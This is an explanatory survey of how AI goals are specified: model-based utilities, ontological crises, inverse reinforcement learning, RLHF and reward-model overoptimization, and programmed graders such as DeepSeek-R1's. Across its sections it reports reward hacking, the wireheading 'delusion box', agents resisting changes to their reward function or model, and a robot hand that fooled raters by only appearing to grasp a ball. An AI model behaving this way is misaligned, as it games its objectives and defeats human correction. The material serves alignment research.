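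Everitt and colleagues prove that some function of the whole history avoids this problem whenever a deterministic policy reliably does the task. The function rewards the agent only as long as it has followed that policy exactly. But designers who could write it would already know what the agent should do at every step, and could program it to do that. A suitable function of the observations can therefore exist even if nobody can write a useful one.

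The method also needs a reward function that the planner can apply to predicted futures. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that this is easiest when the agent knows its reward function. PETS has such a formula, but a reward formula for paperclips would need some part of the predicted state to represent paperclips.

### Writing the goal in terms of the agent's model

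In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world. He started from his own motives. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. He was evaluating his mental model of the dogs, and watching a film about happy dogs would not have changed his evaluation.

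A Hibbard agent works in two steps. It finds the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, favouring simpler models. It then averages the utility of everything that might be happening according to that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

Here z is a possible sequence of the model's internal states, and the sum runs over all such sequences.

In one of his examples, an agent has a sensor that shows whether a switch is on or off. The switch takes a new random position every four steps. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its previous action matched the switch's current position. If it watches the switch, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The agent also has a delusion box that can make its sensor show any position. While it uses the box, it loses track of the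 real switch and its average utility falls to 0.5, so it leaves the box alone. If the utility function had compared the action with the sensor reading instead, the agent could have used the box to get a perfect score.

The agent protects its sensors because it needs accurate estimates to score well. Hibbard points out that this reason disappears in a completely predictable world, since an agent that has learned such a world perfectly gains nothing from watching it. He supports the approach with two examples but doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents.

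Hibbard also considered how people could write the function u_q before the model q exists. They can write it directly if they know the environment completely, as in chess, but not at all if they know nothing about it. For the physical world, which people know partly, he suggested writing a specification that a program would later match to a structure in the learned model. For example, the utility could be 1 when "John Smith is healthy" and 0 otherwise, with John Smith specified by his name, address and photographs. The agent would first train with a temporary utility function that encourages learning, then switch to the permanent one when its model was accurate enough.

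This is the most direct attempt to answer the fourth step of the argument, but it relies on the matching program, which Hibbard takes for granted. The specification may match several things in the model, or it may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning in the hope of finding a match. A program that recognizes a person from photographs has usually learned to do so from examples, so part of this utility function is learned even though people wrote the specification.

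The function also cannot be more accurate than the model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. He argues that an inaccurate model would cause such failures under any utility function. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he accepts that any utility computed from a learned model only approximates what the designers intended.

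A more accurate model can cause trouble too, if it represents the same facts differently. Everitt and colleagues describe a model that represents 90% confidence in the first of two possible states as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that treats the first number as the probability of success would then encourage the opposite behaviour.

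An agent that foresees this may have an incentive to resist learning by stopping its model from changing, for the same reason the paperclip agent blocked the update to its reward function. Everitt and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions to before, an agent that ignores future changes to its model lacks this incentive. But its reward function will still be wrong for the new code unless someone updates it.

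### Translating a goal into a new model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied agents that replace one model of the world with another. An ontology is the set of states or objects that a model uses to describe the world. If an agent's utility function refers to things in its old ontology, and the new one doesn't contain them, the agent can't tell which outcomes are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

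His example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model of physics, atoms are no longer basic objects with clear boundaries, and the new model may not include them. The agent then needs a way to translate its goal into the terms of the new model.

Let U be the agent's utility function on the old states, and let φ be a map that gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The agent keeps U and assigns each new state the average of U over the old states, weighted by these probabilities. The resulting utility function on the new states is written U∘φ.

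De Blanc tested this with an agent in a corridor. The agent's goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It at first believes that the corridor has four places, then discovers that there are five.

A program looks for φ and a reverse map, φ⁻¹, that let each model imitate the other. To imitate the new model, it translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of a move there, and translates the result back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts:

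φ⁻¹T₀φ ≈ T₁,

where T₀ and T₁ are the tables of state transitions in the old and new models. The program makes the same comparison in the other direction and also compares what each model expects the agent to see. It then adjusts both maps to reduce the total mismatch. The best of ten runs gave the mapping in this table. The last column adds a second utility function to show what happens to goals that come in degrees.

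| Place in the new model | Corresponding place in the old model | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if the old places were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. Nobody had to label the new places, because the program found the mapping from the structure of the two models. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It takes too much computation for large models and assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same.

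The method can't rank outcomes that the old goal didn't distinguish. Suppose the new model shows that the right-hand end is two rooms, only one of which has a charging dock. Both rooms would probably map to the old right-hand end, so both would get a utility of 1. If the designers cared about charging, they would have to tell the agent.

Two later papers examine when a translation exists. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that have learned different models of the same environment. The models can make identical predictions with very different internal structures, so accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that the agents' concepts correspond. The paper gives conditions under which a concept is guaranteed to translate, and proves that the guarantee still holds when the conditions are slightly violated. It also cites evidence that people and AI systems often arrive at similar concepts.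 This makes the crisis look less likely for ordinary objects, but designers would still have to check that the concepts in their goal meet the conditions.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a simple translation in which a linear function recovers one set of features from another. If people count paperclips and an AI system counts steel and plastic paperclips separately, adding the two counts recovers the human count. A linear translation could not recover the human count if the system only represented the total weight of its products.

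### Objections to the argument

The argument doesn't apply to games with fixed rules, as its supporters accept. In chess, the pieces and squares never change, and the rule for who has won applies to every final position. A planner still needs scores for unfinished games, because it usually can't search to the end. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue calculated these scores with a hand-written formula based on each side's pieces and some features of their positions, while MuZero learns them. The result of each finished game can be used to correct a wrong learned score, but a prediction of how many paperclips will exist in the far future can't be corrected this way, because nobody will ever see the final count.

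Another objection concerns AIXI, which people often use as the standard example of an agent that maximizes a fixed utility function. AIXI is a theoretical agent, proposed by Marcus Hutter, that no real computer could run. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI starts out uncertain about both the reward function and how the environment works. It receives rewards along with its other observations and has to learn what produces the rewards.

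Whether AIXI lacks a utility function, as critics conclude, depends on the definition. Ring and Orseau treat AIXI as an agent whose utility for a history is the latest reward in it. This is formally a utility function, but nobody has to write down which states of the world are good. De Blanc notes that AIXI avoids ontological crises this way because its set of possible observations never changes. However, AIXI is vulnerable to the delusion box, because Ring and Orseau's result for reinforcement learning agents applies to it. The critics' objection therefore affects the choice of example but doesn't refute the argument.

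*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to other utility functions and proves that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function on histories of actions and observations. An ideal agent could therefore pursue a very wide range of goals without a reward signal. However, the designers of a paperclip agent would still have to write a utility function that recognizes paperclips from the agent's actions and observations.

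A third objection is that even if a change in the model breaks a hand-coded utility function, the agent will still act coherently. Some supporters of the argument expect incoherent behaviour, which would limit the harm the agent could do. But a planner that maximizes the expected value of any fixed function acts consistently, whether or not anyone intended that function. Suppose the function reads a number in the agent's internal state that used to track paperclips and now tracks scrap wire. The agent will make scrap wire as competently as it used to make paperclips.

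Incoherence is more likely if the internal code keeps changing. The agent might make scrap wire for a week, then melt it down when the same number comes to stand for something else. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent pushes rocks into the goal area, then removes them to make room for diamonds after its reward function changes. A very capable agent's model might well stabilise, and its behaviour would then be consistent again. Incoherence is therefore a poor safeguard, especially since an agent that foresees such changes may act to prevent them.

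### Finding the intended goal inside the model

Hibbard and de Blanc both start with a goal that people have written and then connect it to the learned model. Supporters of the argument reply that if engineers train this connection on examples, the result is a learned utility function with an extra step. But the connection could come from the structure of the model instead, as it does in de Blanc's corridor. Some researchers have proposed finding the whole goal in that structure.

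*Finding Goals in the World Model*, which three participants in a research training programme wrote in 2022, applies this idea to an agent like EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero. A sufficiently good world model would contain a model of the people around the agent, including the person it should serve, whom the authors call the operator. The agent could therefore work out what the operator wants from its own model of that person. The design has four parts:

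- a world model, which engineers train only to predict observations;
- an "Agentometer", which searches the world model for things that behave like agents and, together with a program that recognizes the operator, estimates the operator's policy;
- a "Utiliscope", which estimates the operator's utility function from that policy;
- a hand-coded search, which looks for actions that score well on the estimated utility function.

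The Utiliscope prefers utility functions that are simple and that the operator is good at satisfying. The authors measure how good a policy π is at satisfying a utility function U by how rarely a random policy would do as well:

g(π, U) = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as π by U).

In the basic version, the probability of a utility function is proportional to

2^(−K(U)) × 2^(g(π, U)),

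where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U.

Suppose the operator likes milk in her coffee but forgets it on some mornings. "Coffee with milk" might take 10 bits to describe. If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as she does, g is 10 and the weight is 2⁻¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ = 1. She might instead want milk except on those mornings. Her behaviour would then be perfect, so perhaps only one random policy in 32,768 does as well, and g is 15. But listing the exceptions might bring the description to 25 bits, so the weight is 2⁻²⁵ × 2¹⁵ = 2⁻¹⁰, about a thousandth of the first. The method therefore gives more weight to the explanation that she wants milk and sometimes forgets it.

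A commenter cited a result by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong that simplicity alone can't separate what people want from how well they pursue it. The operator would behave the same way if she hated milk and was consistently bad at avoiding it. The authors reply that their method also favours competence. If nearly every random policy avoids milk better than she does, g is close to 0, and even if that goal takes only 10 bits to describe, its weight is only about 2⁻¹⁰. This works in the coffee example, but the same preference for competence could mislead the agent about a smoker who wants to quit and keeps failing.

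The authors had tested the calculation only in a very small example with a short list of possible policies and utility functions. They didn't know how to list all the computations inside a neural network, or what form the model of a human would take there. The search might also identify a chess program, a thermostat or natural selection instead of the operator, since each can look like a competent agent with a simple goal. If the world model's concepts differ greatly from human ones, the preference for simplicity may favour strange utility functions. The authors also admit that people may not have anything close enough to a utility function for the method to find.

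The world model has to represent agents to predict them, and the authors worried that some learned part of the system might come to pursue its own goal. One author later called this the main problem with the approach. Another came to doubt that agents of this design would be the first to reach human-level ability.

Even a good estimate of the operator's utility function can lead to bad decisions if the planner treats it as final. Suppose an agent is considering a drastic, irreversible change to the operator's life. The change is worth 100 if she would want it and −100 if she wouldn't, and the agent estimates a 60% chance that she would. Doing nothing is worth 0, and the agent can ask her without lowering any of these values.

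| Option | Value by the current estimate | Value if the agent allows for learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the change now | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = **20** | **20** |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then follow her answer | 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = **60** |

If the planner scores every future by its current average estimate, the change is worth 20 whatever she says. Asking only adds a 40% chance of losing it, so the agent goes ahead without asking. If the planner takes into account that her answer would reveal which utility function is correct, it asks. A commenter on *Finding Goals in the World Model* raised this problem with a similar example and thought that the proposed design, which keeps the utility function separate from the world model, would choose not to ask. Judging futures by the current function protects against tampering when the function is right, but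 here it removes the agent's reason to check its estimate.

Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that treat the intended reward function as unknown and use information from people to learn about it. Under assumptions like the earlier ones, such an agent has an incentive to influence that information only to make it more informative. This could still be harmful, for instance if the agent forcefully interrogated someone about their preferences. The agent also needs a rule for how people's words and actions depend on what they want, such as that people are usually competent. It can't learn this rule from its own data because it never observes the intended reward, so the designers have to write the rule in advance.

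## Reward functions learned from people

An agent can learn what people want only if it has a rule that connects what people do or say with what they want. Researchers have mostly tried two sources of data. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Preference learning shows people two examples of an agent's behaviour, asks which is better, and fits a reward model to the answers. (Inverse reward design applies similar reasoning to reward code that people have already written.)

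### Inferring a reward from behaviour

A hand-coded reward for driving would need a long list of behaviours with a weight for each. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that someone would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Recordings of human drivers already reflect such weights. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that an expert's policy is optimal and infers a reward function from it. An agent can then use that reward to plan in places where the expert never drove.

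Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions fit. Let a₁ be the action the expert takes in each state, and let R list the reward of every state. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_a is the table of probabilities of moving between states under action a, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R gives the value of every state if the expert keeps acting the same way. The condition therefore requires that no other action lead, on average, to a more valuable state.

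If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and every policy passes. Many other rewards pass too. Suppose an observer who doesn't know the corridor robot's reward function watches it drive straight to the dock from every starting place. All three rewards in this table fit that behaviour. The last column shows the best behaviour under each reward if the robot stood three steps from the dock, a trapdoor opened one step behind it, and falling in ended the run.

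| Reward | Return for driving to the dock | Return for the trapdoor | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 everywhere | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| +1 on docking | 0.81 | 0 | Dock |
| −1 for every step | −2.71 | −1 | Trapdoor |

The zero reward can't simply be ruled out. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent with no preferences could behave in any way. An algorithm that always recognized such an agent would have to misidentify some agents that do have preferences.

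Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb to choose among the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. First, they preferred rewards that make the expert's action much better than the next best one, with a limit on how large rewards can be. This rule excludes a reward that is zero everywhere. Second, they preferred small rewards that are zero in most states. Both rules came from the designers, since the expert's behaviour fits the rejected rewards equally well.

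Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a designer who only wants an optimal policy doesn't need the exact reward, as long as every reward that fits the data has the same optimal policies as the true one. For instance, potential-based shaping changes the reward values but not which policies are optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve a task's optimal policies.

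More varied observations can remove much of the remaining ambiguity. In the corridor, watching the robot near an open trapdoor would distinguish all three rewards. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that usually take better actions but sometimes take worse ones, so how often they choose each action shows how much better one is than another. They prove that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, by watching the agent pursue it under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

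### Separating goals from mistakes

These results depend on the assumption that the observer knows how the agent chooses. People make mistakes, and observation alone cannot show which of their actions are mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer knows the person's whole policy π and wants to find R and p such that

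p(R) = π.

Any R will do. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces π.

Suppose a woman wants to catch the eight o'clock train but misses it about one morning in five, because she underestimates how long breakfast takes. All these explanations predict her behaviour perfectly:

| What she wants | How she plans |
| --- | --- |
| To catch the train | Sensibly, except that she underestimates breakfast |
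| Nothing | She does what she does, whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | She picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing what she does at each moment | She picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| To miss the train | As in the first row, but aiming at the opposite of what she wants |

An assistant that believed the last explanation would try to delay her.

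Preferring the simplest explanation is the obvious remedy, but it does not reliably rule out the second, third and fourth explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a given planner and reward. Any program that produces a fitting pair can also produce her policy with one short extra step, which runs the planner on the reward. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. Those three explanations need little more than a copy of the policy, so they are close to the minimum.

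If her policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and each conversion takes at most 20, no explanation can be shorter than 980 bits, and those three take at most 1,020. A reasonable explanation probably takes more, because it has to include how strong each of her biases is. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of human error has to include many such details. If the reasonable explanation took 1,300 bits, a method that halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit would give each degenerate one at least 2²⁸⁰ times as much weight. The last explanation is nearly the same length as the first, since it only adds two minus signs.

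Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that reasonable explanations are complicated, and they support this with arguments of this kind. The rest of their argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest program.

They conclude that the observer needs assumptions, not drawn from observation, about what people want or how they err. People judge one another's goals all the time and often agree, so they presumably share such assumptions. One such assumption is the preference for competent agents in *Finding Goals in the World Model*. It makes it much less likely that the woman always picks the worst action, but it doesn't count against the possibility that she wants exactly what she does, because she would then be perfectly competent.

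Most work in the field has assumed that people choose an action with probability proportional to exp(value), so that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. This assumption allows for random errors but not systematic ones. If a woman misses her train every Monday by mistake, an agent with this model will tend to conclude that she doesn't want to catch it on Mondays.

### Learning from comparisons

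A person who can't do a backflip can still recognize one. Preference learning relies on this by asking people to judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it. The standard formula for the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

and r is the reward model. This is the assumption about random errors again, applied to a choice between two options. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who will win.

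If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, it predicts a σ(1) = 73% chance that a rater will prefer A. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training raises the chosen option's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rejected option. If training adjusted the scores directly with a step size of 1, a choice of A would move them to 2.27 and 0.73 and raise the prediction to 82%. A choice of B would move them to 1.27 and 1.73 and lower the prediction to 39%. In practice, training adjusts a network's weights, so each choice also changes the scores of similar behaviour that nobody has rated.

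Only differences between scores matter. If every score rose by 100, the predictions would stay the same.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this method to simulated robots and Atari games at a time when most successful agents learned from coded rewards. Three processes ran at once:

- The agent acted and trained on the predicted reward.
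- The system picked pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and a person chose the better clip in each pair.
- The reward model trained on all the answers so far. It scored a clip by adding up its predicted reward for each step.

The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. They also tested the method on tasks with known rewards, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons gave results close to training on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, but with 5,500 human comparisons the agents made substantial progress on most of them. The Q*bert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

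Human judgments sometimes worked better than the game's own score. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car. Raters favoured any progress toward passing one, which in effect shaped the reward. In the robot tasks, agents trained with 1,400 computer-generated comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model had learned to reward whatever usually comes before success. Marklund and colleagues warn about this confusion of means and ends, though it helped in these tasks.

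When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the ball in play endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added human demonstrations and reached superhuman scores on two of nine games without using the games' rewards. They also found that some agents hacked the learned reward.

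Developers later used the same method to train language models to summarize text, answer questions and follow instructions, and it became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

### What stays hand-coded

People write the question that raters answer. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to pick the clip "in which better things happen", then explained what "better" meant in each task. For one walking robot, the first priority was moving to the right, and the height of its centre was the tiebreaker. For a robot arm reaching for a target, they told raters that spending some time near the target and some time far from it was worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. A programmer could have written that instruction as a formula, using a penalty that grows faster than distance, such as the square of the distance.

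Designers also choose the form of the reward model. Christiano and colleagues decided that a clip's score would be the sum of its steps and that the timing of events within a clip would not matter. They assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to

0.9σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05.

The prediction never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in scores, so one careless click can't cause a large correction. The designers also blacked out the game's score on the Atari screens because the reward model could have just learned to read it.

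In the training of language models, designers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The agent trains on

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where y is its answer to the prompt x, π is its current policy and π₀ is the policy it started with. If training has raised the probability of an answer from 1% to 8%, the logarithm is 2.08, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.21. Averaged over the agent's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far the policy has moved. People write this formula and choose β, much as they choose the weights in a hand-coded reward.

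### How true quality falls

A reward model is a proxy for what the raters want, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. Measuring the effect would take a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on the results, and optimized language models to score well on these proxies.

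They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd);
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

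The coefficients α and β (a different β from the one in the penalty) depend on the reward model. The first sets how fast quality rises at the start, and the second how soon it turns down. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

| Answers compared (n) | Distance d | True score |
| --- | --- | --- |
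| 6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0.8 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it at 60,000, where it held up.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

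Policies trained with and without the penalty for drifting had the same gold score at any given distance, so the penalty only made training settle earlier, much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. If the proxy is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true quality on average, so true quality rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes far longer answers than anyone wants. The researchers had seen this happen in other experiments.

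New comparisons should help, as they did in Pong. Gao and colleagues calculate that, in reinforcement learning, covering the same distance in k stages with a newly trained reward model for each would add βd log k to the final score. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same across stages and that the distances are additive.

The experiment probably leaves out part of the problem, because the gold model can't be fooled the way a person can. Christiano and colleagues had earlier used human feedback to train a robot hand, which learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. In this experiment too, a policy that exploits its raters would score well on the gold model.

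Overoptimization also occurs in some newer methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that their results, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to human ones, follow the same curve as those of reinforcement learning. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

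It is still unclear how far a policy can safely move from its starting point when its reward model is trained on a given number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not find an explicit law for it, and that later research often takes the reward model as given. The paper analyses the amount of data and the distance from the starting policy as separate budgets. Its results are theoretical, and it describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal.

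### Why a low error is not enough

Developers normally check a reward model by its average error on data it hasn't seen, but this average can be low even when the model scores rare answers badly. If one kind of answer makes up a share p of the data and the average error is ε, the error on those answers can be as large as ε/p. A small enough ε guarantees accurate scores on everything in the data, but for any fixed ε, the scores of sufficiently rare answers can still be badly wrong.

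Suppose a language model gives ordinary answers 99.9% of the time, and their true reward is 0.2. The other 0.1% are confident nonsense with a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives them 1. The reward model's average error is only 0.001. Without a penalty, the policy that scores highest on this reward model always produces nonsense.

The penalty for drifting helps only if it is strong enough. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward gives each answer a probability proportional to

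π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

With β at 0.1, nonsense gets a weight of 0.001 × e¹⁰ ≈ 22 and ordinary answers get 0.999 × e² ≈ 7.4, so nonsense makes up 75% of the answers and the average true reward falls from 0.2 to 0.05. With β at 0.2, nonsense makes up only 5%. But a designer who doesn't know about the error can't tell which setting is safe, and a stronger penalty also limits real improvements.

### Do learned goals generalise as well as abilities?

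Some people who argue that capable agents must learn their utility functions find this reassuring. They expect the utility function to be a neural network like the rest of the agent, trained in much the same way, so it should generalise about as well as the agent's other abilities. People could correct it with new data. Where it failed, they expect the planner to overfit to noise and act incoherently rather than competently pursue an alien goal.

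A planner favours options that the learned reward function overrates, as the corridor robot did when it compared 100 unfamiliar routes. Supporters of the argument acknowledge this. An agent's cup recognizer mostly has to handle whatever cups the agent encounters, so a learned reward function with the same average accuracy can be less reliable in use.

The experiments by Gao and colleagues partly support the optimists. Larger reward models withstood more optimization, and they found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation error are equally robust, regardless of their size or amount of data. The larger policy didn't exploit a fixed reward model any faster than the smaller one, but they compared only two sizes, and Pan and colleagues found that larger agents often did worse with fixed, hand-written proxies. Gao and colleagues also caution that their models were too weak to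 manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

The expectation that failures would be incoherent looks weaker. The Pong agents that rallied forever and the language models that wrote very long answers behaved consistently, because each had found a pattern that its reward model overrated and that was simple enough to pursue competently.

Abilities and goals also differ in how the agent finds out about errors. A robot that wrongly predicts that a door will open finds out when it pushes. If it wrongly scores an open door as good, opening the door won't reveal the mistake, so a person has to notice it. The optimists' claim is plausible for an agent whose reward model keeps receiving human judgments about its latest behaviour, but much less so for one that plans harder and harder to score well on a fixed reward model.

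### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

A model might predict raters' choices perfectly and still be a poor model of what people value. The formula for comparisons assumes that each option has a fixed score, and training treats each answer as an independent reading of that score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, objects that people's preferences drift, including while they label many examples in a row, and that the way options are displayed can affect which one people choose.

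Combining many people's answers also loses information about how strongly each person feels. Suppose 60% of raters pick a blunt answer over a gentle one. The reward model fits this by scoring the blunt answer 0.41 higher, since σ(0.41) is about 0.6. It would learn the same difference whether a hundred people each had a slight, wavering preference for bluntness or 60 strongly wanted it and 40 found it hurtful. A policy that maximizes this reward is blunt with everyone. Lambert also cites theorems from social choice theory that no way of combining preferences can meet every reasonable standard of fairness at once.

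People's choices also don't always reflect what they value. Some behavioural economists regard preferences as a convenient summary of habits, social norms, duties and legal constraints. A rater might prefer an answer because the company's guidelines require it, or because it sounds confident. The reward model records the choice without the reason, so it can't detect when the reason no longer applies. This is another form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because deciding which choices reflect a person's values requires a judgment beyond the choices themselves.

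These objections matter little for a backflip, which nearly everyone recognizes and nobody minds, but they matter more for a language model that advises millions of people. Lambert observes that developers mostly use RLHF to improve performance on particular skills and seldom measure how well the resulting model matches particular values. He contrasts asking which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better with asking who the president of the United States is. The second question has a right answer, so its reward doesn't have to come from anyone's preferences.

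## Programmed graders in the training of language models

For questions with a right answer, a program can often supply the reward. It compares the model's final answer with an answer key for a maths problem, or runs the model's code against tests for a coding problem. Training then makes passing outputs more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the checking program is a grader. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, notes that the method now underlies most open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Hand-coded rewards have therefore returned to a field that had relied mainly on learned models of human preference.

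### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek described the best-known case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from a language model that had only learned to predict text, and trained it by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions to imitate. The reward for the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had two parts with equal weight:

- The accuracy reward depended on the final answer. In maths, the model had to put its answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could find it and compare it with the key. In coding, the program had to pass prepared test cases.
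- The format reward went to outputs that put the working between one pair of tags, separate from the answer.

Neither part graded the working itself. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million graded answers. Christiano and colleagues had used 5,500 human comparisons for an Atari game. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and it started to check its own steps and try alternative approaches, although neither behavior was in the reward code.

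DeepSeek decided against a neural reward model for these tasks because its researchers had observed that such models are open to reward hacking during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process.

The company trained its final model, DeepSeek-R1, with both hand-coded and learned rewards. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so the researchers added another hand-coded reward, for the share of words in the new model's reasoning that were in the intended language. This slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people prefer readable answers. No rule could measure helpfulness, so they trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, using an earlier DeepSeek model to choose the better answer in each pair. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of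 the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that more steps with these rewards might lead to reward hacking.

### How a pass or a fail changes the model

DeepSeek's training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with other answers to the same question. If the rewards in a group are r₁ to r_G, answer i gets an "advantage" of

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

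Suppose the model writes eight answers and two of them pass. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

| Answers that pass, out of eight | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
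| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

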